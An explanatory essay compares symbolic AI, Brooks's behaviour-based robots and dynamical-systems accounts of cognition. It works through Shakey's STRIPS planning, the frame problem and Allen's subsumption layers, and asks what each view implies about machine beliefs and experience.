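# Brooks's robots, dynamical systems and symbolic AI: what each implies about machine minds

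## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most researchers in artificial intelligence believed that a thinking machine holds symbols that stand for things in the world and reasons by applying rules to them. Roboticists led by Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then challenged this view by building machines that moved around without any central description of their surroundings. Philosophers and modellers, including Tim van Gelder and Randall Beer, also challenged it, arguing that equations for how a system changes over time describe cognition better than programs do. The dispute was partly about engineering and partly about method in psychology, but it also bears on whether a machine can have beliefs or goals and, less directly, on whether it can feel anything.

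### Crossing a room

Suppose a wheeled robot has to reach the door of a room in which several people are standing. Its designers might have it work in four steps: range sensors measure the room, a program turns the measurements into a map with an entry for each person and piece of furniture, a planner searches the map for a clear path, and the motors follow that path. Brooks named this scheme sense-model-plan-act. It is the robotic form of symbolic AI (or classical AI), which stores facts as structured symbols and reasons by applying rules or search to them. The scheme's great advantage is that it lets the robot plan ahead. If the map shows a dead end behind a gap between two people, the planner can reject that route before the robot moves. But people walk about, so someone may already be blocking a path computed from a map two seconds old.

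The other design has no map. It continuously runs two processes, each driven directly by the sensors. One turns the wheels toward the door, more sharply the further the robot points away from it. The other turns them away from anything close and nearly ahead. The robot's path results from the two combined. When somebody steps forward, the second process immediately turns the robot away more strongly, with no plan to revise. Behaviour-based robotics is the practice of building robots this way, from many simple processes that link sensing to action and run in parallel with no central planner.

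People may cross simple rooms in a similar way, without a map. In *A Dynamical Model of Visually-Guided Steering, Obstacle Avoidance, and Route Selection*, Fajen, Warren and colleagues (2003) had volunteers walk around a room twelve metres square, wearing a headset that showed them a goal and sometimes an obstacle. The volunteers turned toward a goal faster when it was further to one side, and more slowly when it was further away. They turned away from an obstacle less when it was further to one side or further away. A model with only these tendencies and a resistance to turning fitted the human turns closely (r² was 0.98 for both goals and obstacles, where 1 is a perfect fit). In the fitted model, only obstacles within about 30 degrees of the heading and less than four metres ahead had much effect.

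The same model also produced route choices, although no part of it compares routes. The simulated walker went round the outside of the obstacle when the obstacle and the goal were within 7 degrees of each other, and cut inside when they were 10 degrees or more apart. Between those angles, its route depended on the distance to the goal. Fajen and colleagues confirmed the general behaviour on a mobile robot. But their experiments on people used one obstacle and no crowd, and they expect mazes to require wider knowledge of the layout than the model uses.

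Their equation describes how a walker's heading changes from moment to moment. This makes their work an example of the dynamical approach, which explains behaviour through quantities in brain, body and surroundings that change together over time. Behaviour-based robotics is a way of building robots, while the dynamical approach is a way of explaining behaviour and can apply to a person or a fly as well as to a robot.

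### From cybernetics to the 1990s

Some of these ideas are older than AI. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, analysed behaviour with differential equations, and Grey Walter built small robots that sought goals. Ross Ashby argued in 1952 that one must model an organism and its environment together. The field named "artificial intelligence" at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 took a different approach, which Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, attributes to the success of search. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program at Dartmouth that proved theorems of logic by searching a tree of subgoals, and search soon became the standard tool. Newell and Simon later developed this practice into a general claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that manipulating symbols is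 necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s, applied the method in the physical world. Brooks complains that Shakey and its immediate successors ran "excruciatingly slowly", even in specially prepared rooms, and that most of their computing went into perception and building models, leaving little for planning and acting. Around 1984 several researchers began looking for machines that could respond quickly enough to a changing world. Brooks published his subsumption architecture, which stacks simple processes in layers, in 1986. He required a robot to have embodiment, meaning a body that senses and acts, and situatedness, meaning that it deals directly with its surroundings instead of with a description of them. Van Gelder's first statements of the dynamical view date from 1992.

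### What a dynamical system is

A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change over time by a rule depending on their present values. A cooling cup of coffee will do as an example. Let T be its temperature in degrees Celsius, in a room at 20 degrees, and let time run in minutes:

dT/dt = −0.1 × (T − 20)

The left side is the rate at which T changes. At 80 degrees the coffee loses 6 degrees a minute, and at 40 degrees it loses 2. A cup that starts at 80 cools to about 42 after ten minutes and 23 after thirty. A cup of iced coffee at 5 degrees warms toward 20 by the same rule. So 20 degrees is an attractor, a state toward which the system moves from nearby states. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle, as in steady walking.

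One number gives the whole state of the coffee. A walker's steering takes at least two, the heading and the rate of turning, and one can picture every combination of the two as a point on a plane. This is the state space: the set of all combinations of values that a system's quantities can take, pictured as a space through which the system moves. With the values that Fajen and colleagues fitted, and the goal's distance held at four metres for simplicity, the steering rule comes to roughly

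turning acceleration = −3.25 × turning rate − 4.5 × angle from the goal

which has the same form as the rule for a weight on a damped spring. A walker who starts 20 degrees off course and not yet turning is 13.5 degrees off after half a second and 5.4 after one second. After two seconds the heading has overshot by about a third of a degree, and then it settles on the goal. The direction of an obstacle acts the opposite way, as a repellor: a heading exactly on it could in principle stay there, but any small deviation grows.

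A bifurcation is a change in the number or type of a system's attractors as some quantity varies smoothly. *Dynamical Systems Approaches to Cognition* (Schöner, 2008) gives the example of houseflies, which turn in flight toward small moving objects. When a fly sees two such objects close together, it flies at a heading between them, because the two pulls add up to one attractor in the middle. If the objects move apart, at some separation the middle stops being stable and an attractor forms at each object. The fly then heads for one or the other, depending on where it was pointing and on chance. Dynamicists can use bifurcations to explain how a continuous process produces a definite choice without any step that lists the options.

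The remaining term is coupling. Two systems are coupled when each continuously affects how the other changes. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, gives a more formal definition, in which some parameters of each system are, or depend on, the changing quantities of the other. In the coffee equation, the room's temperature affects the cup but the cup has no effect on the room, so the 20 is a fixed parameter. If the cup were sealed in a small box, the coffee would warm the air and the warmer air would slow the cooling, so the coffee and the air would be coupled. A walker and a room are coupled too, since each step alters what the walker sees, which alters the next step. Dynamicists rely heavily on this idea. If the behaviour belongs to the coupled pair, even a complete description of the walker's brain will not explain it on its own.

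### What counts as a representation

A representation is an inner state that stands for something, that the system uses as standing for it, and that can be wrong about it. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, borrows Peter Wallis's example of a rock hanging from a tree at an Australian club. A sign explains that when the rock is wet it is raining, and when it swings it is windy. The rock carries information about the weather, as smoke does about fire, but it does not represent the weather. It does not use its wetness to stand for rain, and it is not mistaken if somebody empties a bucket of water over it on a dry day.

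The planning robot's map seems to count as a representation. An entry stands for a person by the window, the planner routes the robot around that spot, and if the person has left, the entry is false and the robot makes a pointless detour. The mapless robot is harder to judge. A signal from its range sensor varies with the distance to the nearest person and helps turn the wheels, and dirt on the sensor can make the signal too weak. One could describe this as an error about the person, or merely as a physical fault with a bad effect. In the parallel case of the fly, Schöner argues that neurons "estimate" the target's direction only in an abstract sense, because the estimate is implicit in the circuit that drives the flight muscles and is not available for any other purpose. Someone with a less strict standard for representation will find one in the fly. A good deal of the argument over particular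 robots is about how strict that standard should be, and much less of it is about how the robots work.

### Three questions about machine minds

Writers on these machines often run together questions that need separate answers:

- Does the machine behave intelligently? Tests can largely settle this, given agreement on which tasks count.
- Are any of its states about anything? Philosophers call this property intentionality. It has no special connection with intending: a belief about the weather has it, and so does a fear of dogs.
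- Does it have experience? A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain or with seeing red.

Brooks mostly answered the question about behaviour. On intentionality, he endorsed a view he credits to Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, that an observer can legitimately talk about a machine's beliefs and goals even if the machine manipulates no symbolic data structures. This view does not settle whether the beliefs are in the robot or only in the observer's description of it. On experience, he had little more than a hunch that thought and consciousness would emerge without anyone programming them in.

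Müller thinks robots without central control might become fully intelligent agents, because he sees no argument that intelligent action requires consciousness. He doubts that they could be conscious, because experience seems to him to need a central "I" that has it, though he concedes that this is close to a tautology. The sense of being a single agent in charge is also weak evidence about how a brain works. Brooks had already pointed to patients in whom surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When one half lacks information that the other has acted on, it makes up an explanation, apparently in good faith, instead of admitting ignorance. A system with no central controller might likewise experience itself as a unified "I".

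### Functionalism and the symbolic account of belief

Symbolic AI's answer to the question about intentionality drew on functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, pain is whatever state bodily damage typically causes and which in turn causes wincing and a wish for the pain to stop. The material therefore does not matter, and a state in a silicon chip would be a belief if it played the role of one.

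A symbolic program appears to contain such states. Suppose the planning robot stores a structure meaning "a person is at the window". Perception put it there, the planner treats it as true, and together with the goal of reaching the door it leads the robot to go round. The structure seems to play the role of a belief, and the stored goal that of a desire. The program also suggests how meaning could have effects in a physical device, which had long been a puzzle. A computer responds only to the shapes of its symbols, but a programmer can choose rules so that operations on those shapes fit the symbols' meanings. For example, from "a person is at the window" and "path A passes the window" the machine derives "path A is blocked". Wheeler identifies this as a main reason why the ideas of mind as representation and mind as computation went together so naturally.

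The mapless robot is harder to describe this way. It also goes round the person, and an observer would say that it "knows" the person is there and "wants" to reach the door. But no single item inside the robot plays either role. Several control loops, together with the body and the room, produce the behaviour. This is compatible with functionalism, which never required beliefs to be sentence-like structures, but the robot's beliefs, if it has any, don't each correspond to one stored symbol. One can conclude that the robot has no beliefs, that having a belief depends on the whole pattern of behaviour, or that the robot's sensor signals are beliefs of a very minimal sort.

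Müller presses from the other side and denies that the planning robot is any better off. When programmers say that a system has an "intention" because a plan in its library is "activated", they are, he argues, describing their own labels. The symbols represent something for the people who read them and nothing for the machine. A functionalist can reply that the labels are indeed the programmers' but the causal roles are not: rename every symbol and the robot still goes round the person. How far that reply succeeds depends on whether causal role is enough for meaning. Even if it is, experience remains a separate matter, because a state could conceivably play the whole role of pain in a machine that feels nothing. (Müller himself thinks that in human beings, at least, this is impossible, since he takes conscious experience to be one of the causes of what people do.)

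### Two movements with separate origins

Brooks and the dynamicists both attacked symbolic AI, but their approaches began separately. Brooks came to his position through the practical failures of mobile robots, and he built his machines from finite state machines, devices with a small fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. He had reservations about differential equations, the mathematics dynamicists favor, and held that they had confined cybernetics to situations in which conditions do not change quickly. Van Gelder's *The Proper Treatment of Cognition* (1992) starts from a dispute among theorists about neural networks and computation, and proposes that cognition is the movement of a system through its state space.

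Others connected work on robots with dynamical systems theory. Wheeler argued in 1993 that the best reasons for van Gelder's view come from research on robots and simulated animals that act in a world, because researchers in that field need to describe coupling. Schöner later went further and called dynamical systems theory the language in which the embodied, situated view of cognition can become a scientific theory.

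The link between Brooks's robotics and the dynamical approach is a proposal, and one can accept either without the other. A robot that crosses a busy office without a map is evidence that the task needs no map, but not that differential equations explain the robot better than a diagram of its finite state machines does. Similarly, the steering equation fits human walkers whether their brains take the obstacle's distance directly from the eyes or from a stored model of the room, and a robot could use the equation with distances from either source. Calling a mind a dynamical system also does not by itself rule out symbolic AI, because in van Gelder's 1992 framework digital computers are dynamical systems too, of a special kind. Beer, who works within the dynamical movement, accepts this point in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*. He argues that the bare mathematical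 idea is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything, and that the dynamical approaches are too varied to come under a single hypothesis.

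## Shakey: a robot that planned with symbols

Shakey was a real robot that planned like the one in the room-crossing example. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed it between 1966 and 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the most useful parts of the project's technical reports, which describe in detail how Shakey stored facts about its surroundings and acted on them.

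### The robot and its rooms

Shakey was a motorised platform about three feet long and two feet wide. A head on top, which could turn and tilt, carried a television camera and an optical range finder. Seven "cat-whisker" switches around the edge detected bumps, and a bar at the front detected contact with whatever the robot was pushing. It had no arm, so it could only push objects. Its programs ran on a separate computer linked by radio. In the final 1971 version, that computer had a little under a megabyte of memory.

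The team decided at the outset not to do much research on vision. They thought existing methods would be good enough for a reasonably rich environment, and that work on perception could go on separately. They then made the environment easy to see. The only objects were boxes and wedges with plain red, grey or white surfaces. The designers had tried black for contrast, but it didn't reflect enough light for the range finder. Red did, and it still looked dark to the camera. They chose floor tiles without visible markings, ran a dark strip along the foot of each wall, and used even overhead lighting to remove most shadows. The program that checked whether a path was clear still gave false alarms, at first because the camera picked up the texture of the tiles at steep angles, and later because of shadows and reflections.

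Shakey's model of the world was a list of statements in predicate calculus, a logical notation that applies properties and relations to named things. For example, INROOM(BOX1, R2) means that box 1 is in room 2. For one set of experiments in seven rooms, the list began with 170 statements. They covered walls, doors, boxes, the robot's heading and the tilt of its camera. One statement gave the estimated error in the robot's recorded position. This estimate grew with each movement, and when it passed a set limit, the robot photographed a landmark such as a door frame and corrected the recorded position. Like the entries in the room-crossing robot's map, these statements count as representations.

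A person typed a task in English, and a program translated it into a logical statement of the goal. A planner called STRIPS then worked out a sequence of actions, and an executive program called PLANEX carried them out one at a time. Each action was a ready-made routine, such as going through a door, built from simpler commands to roll, turn or take a picture. Routines used the camera only to answer specific questions, such as exactly where a box was, and the robot never analysed a whole scene.

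### A plan for fetching a box

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described the planner, and Nilsson's volume includes a small example of it at work. The robot is in room R1 and a box is in the next room, R2. The goal is to have some box in R1. The planner starts from these facts:

- INROOM(ROBOT, R1)
- INROOM(BOX1, R2)
- BOX(BOX1)
- CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2)
- CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3)
- a general rule that a door connecting one room to another also connects the second to the first

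It also has two operators, which describe what the robot's actions require and change. Each has a precondition, a delete list of facts the action makes false, and an add list of facts it makes true.

| | GOTHRU(door, from, to) | PUSHTHRU(box, door, from, to) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The robot goes through a door | The robot pushes a box through a door |
| Precondition | INROOM(ROBOT, from); CONNECTS(door, from, to) | INROOM(box, from); INROOM(ROBOT, from); CONNECTS(door, from, to) |
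| Delete list | the robot's old room | the robot's old room; the box's old room |
| Add list | INROOM(ROBOT, to) | INROOM(ROBOT, to); INROOM(box, to) |

The search works backward from the goal until it reaches something the robot can do at once:

1. A theorem prover tries to derive "some box is in R1" from the facts and fails. The unfinished proof shows that INROOM(BOX1, R1) would complete it.
2. STRIPS looks through the add lists for an operator that could supply this fact and finds PUSHTHRU, with BOX1 as the box and R1 as the destination. The operator's precondition becomes a new goal.
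3. If the push starts in R2 and uses door D1, only one part of the precondition is missing: INROOM(ROBOT, R2).
4. GOTHRU can supply that, and its own precondition already holds, because the robot is in R1 and D1 leads from R1 to R2.
5. STRIPS applies GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) to the model. It deletes INROOM(ROBOT, R1) and adds INROOM(ROBOT, R2).
6. The precondition for the push now holds, so STRIPS applies PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1), which moves both the robot and the box to R1 in the model.
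7. The theorem prover tries the original goal again and succeeds.

The finished plan is to go through D1 and then push the box back through it. The robot has not moved yet, because STRIPS made all the changes in hypothetical versions of the model. This method of finding a difference between the present state and the goal, and then an action to reduce it, comes from Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver. In larger problems, several operators may supply the same missing fact, and STRIPS then explores the alternatives as branches of a tree.

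Fikes and Nilsson timed the planner on three tasks in a simulated layout of four rooms and a corridor. Planning took 66 seconds for pushing three boxes together, 113 for turning on a light and 123 for going to a spot in another room. Proving theorems took up roughly three quarters of the time or more in each case. The plan for the light was also clumsy. The switch was high on a wall, and STRIPS had the robot climb onto a box, climb down again, push the box to the switch and climb up a second time. (The real Shakey could not climb or work a switch at all.)

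### When somebody moves a box

A plan made this way depends on the model staying accurate while the robot carries it out. STRIPS therefore stored, with each plan, the facts each step required and the earlier steps meant to establish them. After every action, PLANEX checked these requirements against the current model and ran the latest step from which the rest of the plan could still succeed. If Shakey tried to go through D1 but was still in R1, PLANEX would repeat the step. If someone had carried the robot into R2, PLANEX would skip to the push. If the model showed that the box was now in R3, neither step would help, and STRIPS would have to make a new plan.

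However, the model did not update automatically when the box moved. If somebody took the box away while the camera was off, INROOM(BOX1, R2) would stay on the list. Shakey would drive to the box's recorded position and roll forward to make contact, and the routine would fail when the whiskers touched nothing near the expected distance.

The SRI team designed an experiment to test how Shakey recovered from surprises, and later carried it out and filmed it. Shakey was to block a doorway with a box, and its plan took it through a room whose contents the model listed as unknown. The experimenters put an extra box in front of the door Shakey was to leave that room by. The camera routine was to detect an obstruction, measure it, name it BOX3 and add it to the model, along with the fact that it blocked the door. STRIPS had stored the plan with blanks for the rooms and doors, so PLANEX could fill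 them in differently and send Shakey through another room without any new planning. In a second task, Shakey had to clear the blocked door, and STRIPS reused four steps of the first plan to get it there.

This is real flexibility, which a robot replaying a fixed list of movements would lack. But the world had to change slowly. The SRI team noted that the robot moved very slowly and that its camera, kept off to save the batteries, needed about ten seconds to warm up. Brooks adds that a "gremlin" would typically move a block only once in a run of many hours. Shakey did not perceive the block moving, but it might discover the change later if it mattered to what the robot was doing. Its one fast response to the unexpected was to stop its wheels when a whisker touched something. This reflex did not involve the model, and a program could override it.

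### Holding a symbol and having a belief

Three years after the project ended, Newell and Simon (1975) set out the physical symbol system hypothesis in full in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture published in 1976. The hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is a machine that contains physical patterns, called symbols, which combine into larger expressions, and processes that create, alter, copy and destroy those expressions. An ordinary computer comes very close to being one.

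Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. Their standard for "general" was the range of human action: behaving suitably for one's ends and adapting to the demands of the surroundings, in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

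They also said that a symbolic expression designates an object if having the expression allows the system to affect the object, or to behave in ways that depend on the object. BOX1 designates a particular painted box because Shakey's programs can use the name to look up the box's position, drive the robot there and push the box.

The hypothesis is about intelligent action, but together with functionalism it implies that believing the box is in R2 means having a structure that designates this state of affairs and using it appropriately. The believer draws conclusions from the structure, uses it to choose actions, and gives it up when the evidence goes against it. A suitable program could then have beliefs in the same sense that people do, whether or not it felt anything.

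Shakey meets some of these conditions. It derives consequences from INROOM(BOX1, R2), acts on it and can replace it, but can do very little else with it. A person who believes that there is a box in the next room can wonder who left it there, or think of sitting on it. A functionalist could say that Shakey has a very thin belief, or that a state with so few uses isn't a belief yet. John Searle later rejected the whole approach, arguing that no amount of symbol manipulation is enough for understanding. The definition of designation also has a gap, because it rests on access to the object. If someone has taken the box away and burned it, Shakey's entry gives access to nothing, yet we would then want to say that the robot has a false belief about the box.

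Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was two decades of programs that played chess, solved puzzles and interpreted scenes. Their evidence for necessity included computer models that matched the reasoning of people who solved problems aloud. They also argued that no rival theory was comparably precise. This last point is weak evidence for necessity, because the lack of a good alternative in 1975 does not show that none is possible.

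### What stays the same when a box moves

The two-step plan left out where everything else is after Shakey pushes BOX1 into R1, which turned out to be a hard question. Suppose that a second box, BOX2, is in R3. Anyone would assume that BOX2 is still there after the push, but in ordinary logic this does not follow from a description of what the push does. The designer has to add a statement that pushing one box leaves other boxes where they are, another that it leaves doors open or closed as they were, and so on. With 20 kinds of action and 50 properties that can change, there could be up to 1,000 such statements. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

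The frame problem was a practical obstacle. Cordell Green had built a planner that worked entirely by proving theorems, and Fikes and Nilsson report that difficulties connected with the frame problem kept it from solving any but trivial problems. It could not find a plan for gathering three boxes together, while STRIPS found a four-step plan. STRIPS avoids the frame problem by keeping every fact in the model unless an action's delete list removes it. For example, BOX2 remains in R3 because nothing in PUSHTHRU mentions it.

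The convention works only if the delete lists are right. Suppose a lamp is standing on BOX1. When Shakey pushes the box into R1, the lamp goes with it, but PUSHTHRU deletes only the old locations of the robot and the box, so the model still has the lamp in R2. Fikes and Nilsson partly remedied such side effects by linking each derived fact, such as one box being next to another, to the basic facts it rested on. The program dropped the derived fact when any of those basic facts changed, but somebody still had to foresee the link. The SRI team found a similar flaw in a stored plan for pushing two objects to two places. If STRIPS filled both blanks with the same box, the plan appeared to put one box in two places at once. The team fixed this by adding a condition that the objects be different.

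Logicians later looked for a way to state the general principle that things stay as they are unless something changes them. McCarthy and others developed logics that allow conclusions by default, but in 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that simple versions went wrong even in a very short story. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. The logic allowed the expected ending, but it equally allowed one in which the gun mysteriously became unloaded during the wait and the victim lived. In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution that needs only one statement for each property that can change. For the location of a box it would be roughly:

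*A box is in a room after an action if and only if the action moved it there, or it was there already and the action did not move it out.*

This implies that BOX2 stays in R3, with no separate statement for each action. Fifty properties then need about fifty statements instead of a thousand. Reiter's method solves the frame problem in its original, narrow sense, provided the designer has listed everything that can cause a change.

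Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor have also used the name "frame problem" for a wider problem. When a person sees a box move, they revise the few beliefs that matter, apparently without checking the thousands of others they hold. The beliefs that matter might be about a door the box was propping open, or a person whose lunch was inside it. Reiter's statements describe what changes and what doesn't, once a designer has decided which properties and causes to include. They do not explain how a mind picks out what is relevant in a situation that nobody has described for it in advance.

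### Dreyfus on know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been making a more general objection since the mid-1960s, most fully in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that symbolic AI mistakes skill for knowledge of facts. People know how far to stand from a stranger in a lift, but few could state a rule for it, and any rule would need exceptions for crowded lifts, deaf strangers and emergencies. Even with the exceptions written down, one would need further rules for recognising which kind of situation one is in. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and shared way of life let them make sense of a situation before they state any facts about it.

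Newell and Simon gave one reply to this objection in their lecture, though without naming Dreyfus. They acknowledged that some people had rejected their hypothesis on philosophical grounds, but held that only empirical evidence could decide the matter, and that the programs had not yet reached any visible limit. Another reply was to write down far more facts. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat began a ten-year project to give a computer the everyday knowledge that encyclopaedia writers assume their readers already have. Brooks, drawing on a commentary by Brian Smith, observed in 1991 that the project's early years had gone into looking for a more primitive level of knowledge than its planners had expected to need. That looks like the regress Dreyfus had predicted, although slow progress does not prove that the task is impossible.

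Shakey's design suggests a further reply to Dreyfus. The robot's ability to push a box was a program rather than a list of facts about pushing. The program drove the robot to the right side of the box, made contact, checked the whiskers and tried again if the box slipped off. The SRI team compared such routines to the built-in abilities of animals, such as walking. A symbolic system can therefore contain some know-how in the form of procedures, and Dreyfus has to argue that such procedures will never be flexible enough. Shakey's routines are weak evidence against that claim, since they worked on painted boxes in prepared rooms.

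### Who did the abstraction

Brooks agreed with some of Dreyfus's views, but his main complaint was about whether the program or the researchers did the work. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes his argument. Brooks imagines an AI program with two facts about chairs, that a person can sit on one and that a person can stand on one. Both are true, but they leave out nearly everything involved in recognising a chair, such as the many shapes, sizes and materials chairs come in. They are still all the program needs for one kind of puzzle. A hungry person is sitting on a chair in a room where bananas hang from the ceiling, just out of reach. Given symbols for the person, the chair and the bananas, a planner can soon work out that the person should move the chair and stand on it.

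Brooks points out that nobody set such problems by showing the program a photograph. A young child could look at the picture and suggest what to do. For the program, the researchers first had to decide that the chair's height mattered and its colour did not, and reduce the scene to a few symbols, which left the program little to do but search. Brooks held that this reduction is the essence of intelligence and the hard part of the problem.

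The light-switch task for STRIPS is almost the same puzzle, and Fikes and Nilsson call it a robot version of "Monkey and Bananas". The planner was told that the box was a type of object a robot can climb, and none of its listed operators was irrelevant enough to mislead it for long. The complaint is less fair to Shakey as a whole, because its vision routines did turn camera images into symbols. When Shakey met an unexpected box, it measured and named the box without help. But it also recorded the box as pushable, which the SRI team admitted was perhaps optimistic, since Shakey could not tell from a picture whether a box could be pushed. The guess was reasonable because of the painted blocks people had chosen for Shakey's world.

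The SRI team saw part of this. They wrote that perhaps the most important result of their work on vision was appreciating how complex the problem was, and that their own first step had been very small. Brooks concluded from this that researchers should stop trying to build a complete internal description of the world. One could also conclude that planning needs better perception, or a better source of abstractions than a researcher's list. Language models now provide roughly such a source when they serve as planners.

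Brooks's argument also leaves open whether a machine can do without abstractions altogether. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) replied that creatures without concepts can do a startling amount, but that beyond a certain point perception, learning and control all need representations. Shakey got around the blocked door because it had such a representation, a model that included a second route through a room it could not see.

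## Allen: layers of behaviour without a central model

Fourteen small programs controlled Brooks's first robot, Allen. They ran side by side and passed messages to one another. They kept the robot away from people and furniture, made it wander, and sent it toward distant parts of the room. Allen had no list of facts like Shakey's and no planner to search one. It worked in a cluttered laboratory and a computer machine room, where nobody had painted the obstacles or prepared the floor.

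The project began in January 1985, according to *MIT Mobile Robots* (Flynn and Brooks, 1987). That September, Brooks (1985) described the control system in a memo, *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, and demonstrated it on a simulated robot. The journal article of the same name (Brooks, 1986) also demonstrated it on a real robot. This robot was about 17 inches across and 30 inches high, with a ring of twelve sonars, sensors that measure distance by timing an echo. Like Shakey, it did most of its computing on a separate machine linked by radio.

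A robot built on the sense-model-plan-act scheme could not run until all four parts existed. Brooks divided the work by behaviour instead. He listed eight levels of competence. Level 0 is to avoid contact with objects, level 1 is to wander about without hitting anything, and level 2 is to explore by heading for distant places that look reachable. The designer builds and debugs a complete robot that manages level 0, never alters that system again, and adds the next layer on top of it. Later levels include building maps, reasoning about identifiable objects and making plans to change the world. The 1986 article calls map making "of crucial importance". Brooks came to reject models only after designing this subsumption architecture, as his robots turned out to do well without them.

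### Small machines joined by wires

Each of Allen's programs, which Brooks called modules, is a finite state machine with a little storage added. Avoid, for example, has four states. In the first it waits for two messages: a force, which is the combined push of the obstacles around the robot, and a heading, which is a direction of travel supplied by another module. In the second it adds the two and stores the result. In the third it checks whether the result is large enough to act on, and goes back to waiting if the movement would take less than a second. Otherwise it enters the fourth state, sends a motor command and goes back to waiting. No module that Brooks had written needed more than sixteen states.

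Modules communicate only along fixed connections, which Brooks called wires, although in Allen they were part of the software. The modules have no shared memory, and a sender gets no acknowledgement. Each input holds one message, and a new message overwrites the old one even if the module hasn't read it, so messages are often lost. This usually does little harm, because a newer reading is more useful than the one it replaces.

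A higher layer can interfere with a lower one by attaching an extra wire to it. In suppression, the wire attaches to a module's input, and a message on it replaces the usual messages for a set time. In inhibition, the wire attaches to a module's output, and a message on it blocks whatever the module sends for a set time without replacing it. Avoid suppresses the input of Turn, the module that steers the robot, so Turn carries out Avoid's commands instead of those from the lowest layer. While the third layer looks for somewhere to go, it keeps the robot in place by using inhibition to stop the wandering.

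The lower modules keep computing throughout. If the higher layer breaks down or is too slow, the set time runs out and the lower layer's messages get through again. At first Brooks used long set times, so one message could hold a connection for a long time. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) reports a much shorter time of two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots, so a higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control.

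### Avoid, wander, explore

The lowest layer has six modules. Sonar reads the sensors once a second, discards invalid readings and produces a map of distances and directions centred on the robot. Collide sends a halt signal if the map shows anything dead ahead. Feelforce treats each echo as a push away from the object that caused it, inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and adds the pushes together. If the total is above a threshold, Runaway sends a command to move away. Turn then rotates the robot on the spot, and Forward rolls it ahead, stopping early if a halt signal arrives.

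With only this layer running, Allen found an open space and stayed there until somebody came near. Two people could herd it through a doorway or between rows of disk drives. It ran for several hours without hitting anything, although Brooks admits that the people moving around it were careful to move slowly. Earlier mobile robot projects had usually postponed dealing with moving obstacles and never got to it, whereas Allen handled them in its first layer.

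The second layer adds two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander produces a new random heading about every ten seconds. Avoid adds this heading to the push that Feelforce has already computed and sends the result to Turn, where it suppresses Runaway's command. The new layer thus uses part of the old one and overrides another part, but Collide can still stop the robot.

The third layer has six more modules. Status reports whether the robot is moving, and when it has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook stops the wandering and starts a search for a destination. Brooks meant the Stereo module to find corridors of free space with a pair of cameras, but that program was not ready, so he used a sonar-based substitute that usually picked the most distant point in the room. Look rejects poor candidates and passes a good one to Pathplan as an angle and a distance. Pathplan then sends headings to Avoid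 to replace the random ones.

Avoid may change these headings to get round an obstacle, so the robot does not always go where Pathplan sends it. The last module, Integrate, keeps a running total of the robot's actual movements, measured at the wheels. Suppose the goal is 5 metres straight ahead, and the robot swerves round a person, travelling 2 metres at 30 degrees to the right. It is now 1.7 metres further forward and 1 metre too far to the right. The goal is 3.4 metres away, 17 degrees to the left of the original heading, and Pathplan sends the robot that way. Brooks reports that Allen made detours when people walked in front of it but still reached its goal, even when it had to squeeze between obstacles.

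### Adding up the pushes

An example with invented distances shows how the first two layers combine. Four of the twelve sonars pick up an echo, and the other eight point at open space. The strength of each push is 1 divided by the square of the distance, in arbitrary units. The last two columns split each push into a forward part and a rightward part, where negative values mean backward or leftward.

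| Direction of the object | Distance (m) | Strength of push | Forward part | Rightward part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 2.0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 30 degrees left | 2.0 | 0.25 | −0.22 | +0.13 |
| 90 degrees left | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 90 degrees right | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Total | | | −0.47 | +0.88 |

The total points to the right and somewhat backward, so Runaway alone would make the robot turn about 118 degrees to the right and move off. Now suppose Wander's heading is straight ahead, with an invented strength of 2. Adding the two gives a forward part of 2 − 0.47 = 1.53 and leaves the rightward part at 0.88, so the robot heads about 30 degrees to the right of Wander's heading.

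If the object on the left is a person who moves to half a metre away, the push from that side rises from 1 to 4, and at the next calculation the direction becomes 68 degrees to the right. No module has identified the object as a person or computed that it is approaching.

### The same rule as a field of arrows

The calculation gives a direction for any position the robot might occupy. If the furniture and the desired heading stay fixed, one can draw a grid of arrows on a plan of the room, each showing which way the rule would send the robot from that point. The arrows bend round the furniture, and a robot placed anywhere will roughly follow them. This makes the rule a dynamical system whose state space is the floor plan.

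This picture helps to explain one of Allen's failures. When the sonars gave a false reading, the third layer sometimes chose a goal on the far side of a wall. Suppose that the pull of the goal has an invented strength of 2, that the wall is straight ahead at a distance of d metres, and that nothing else is near. Then

net pull toward the wall = 2 − 1/d²

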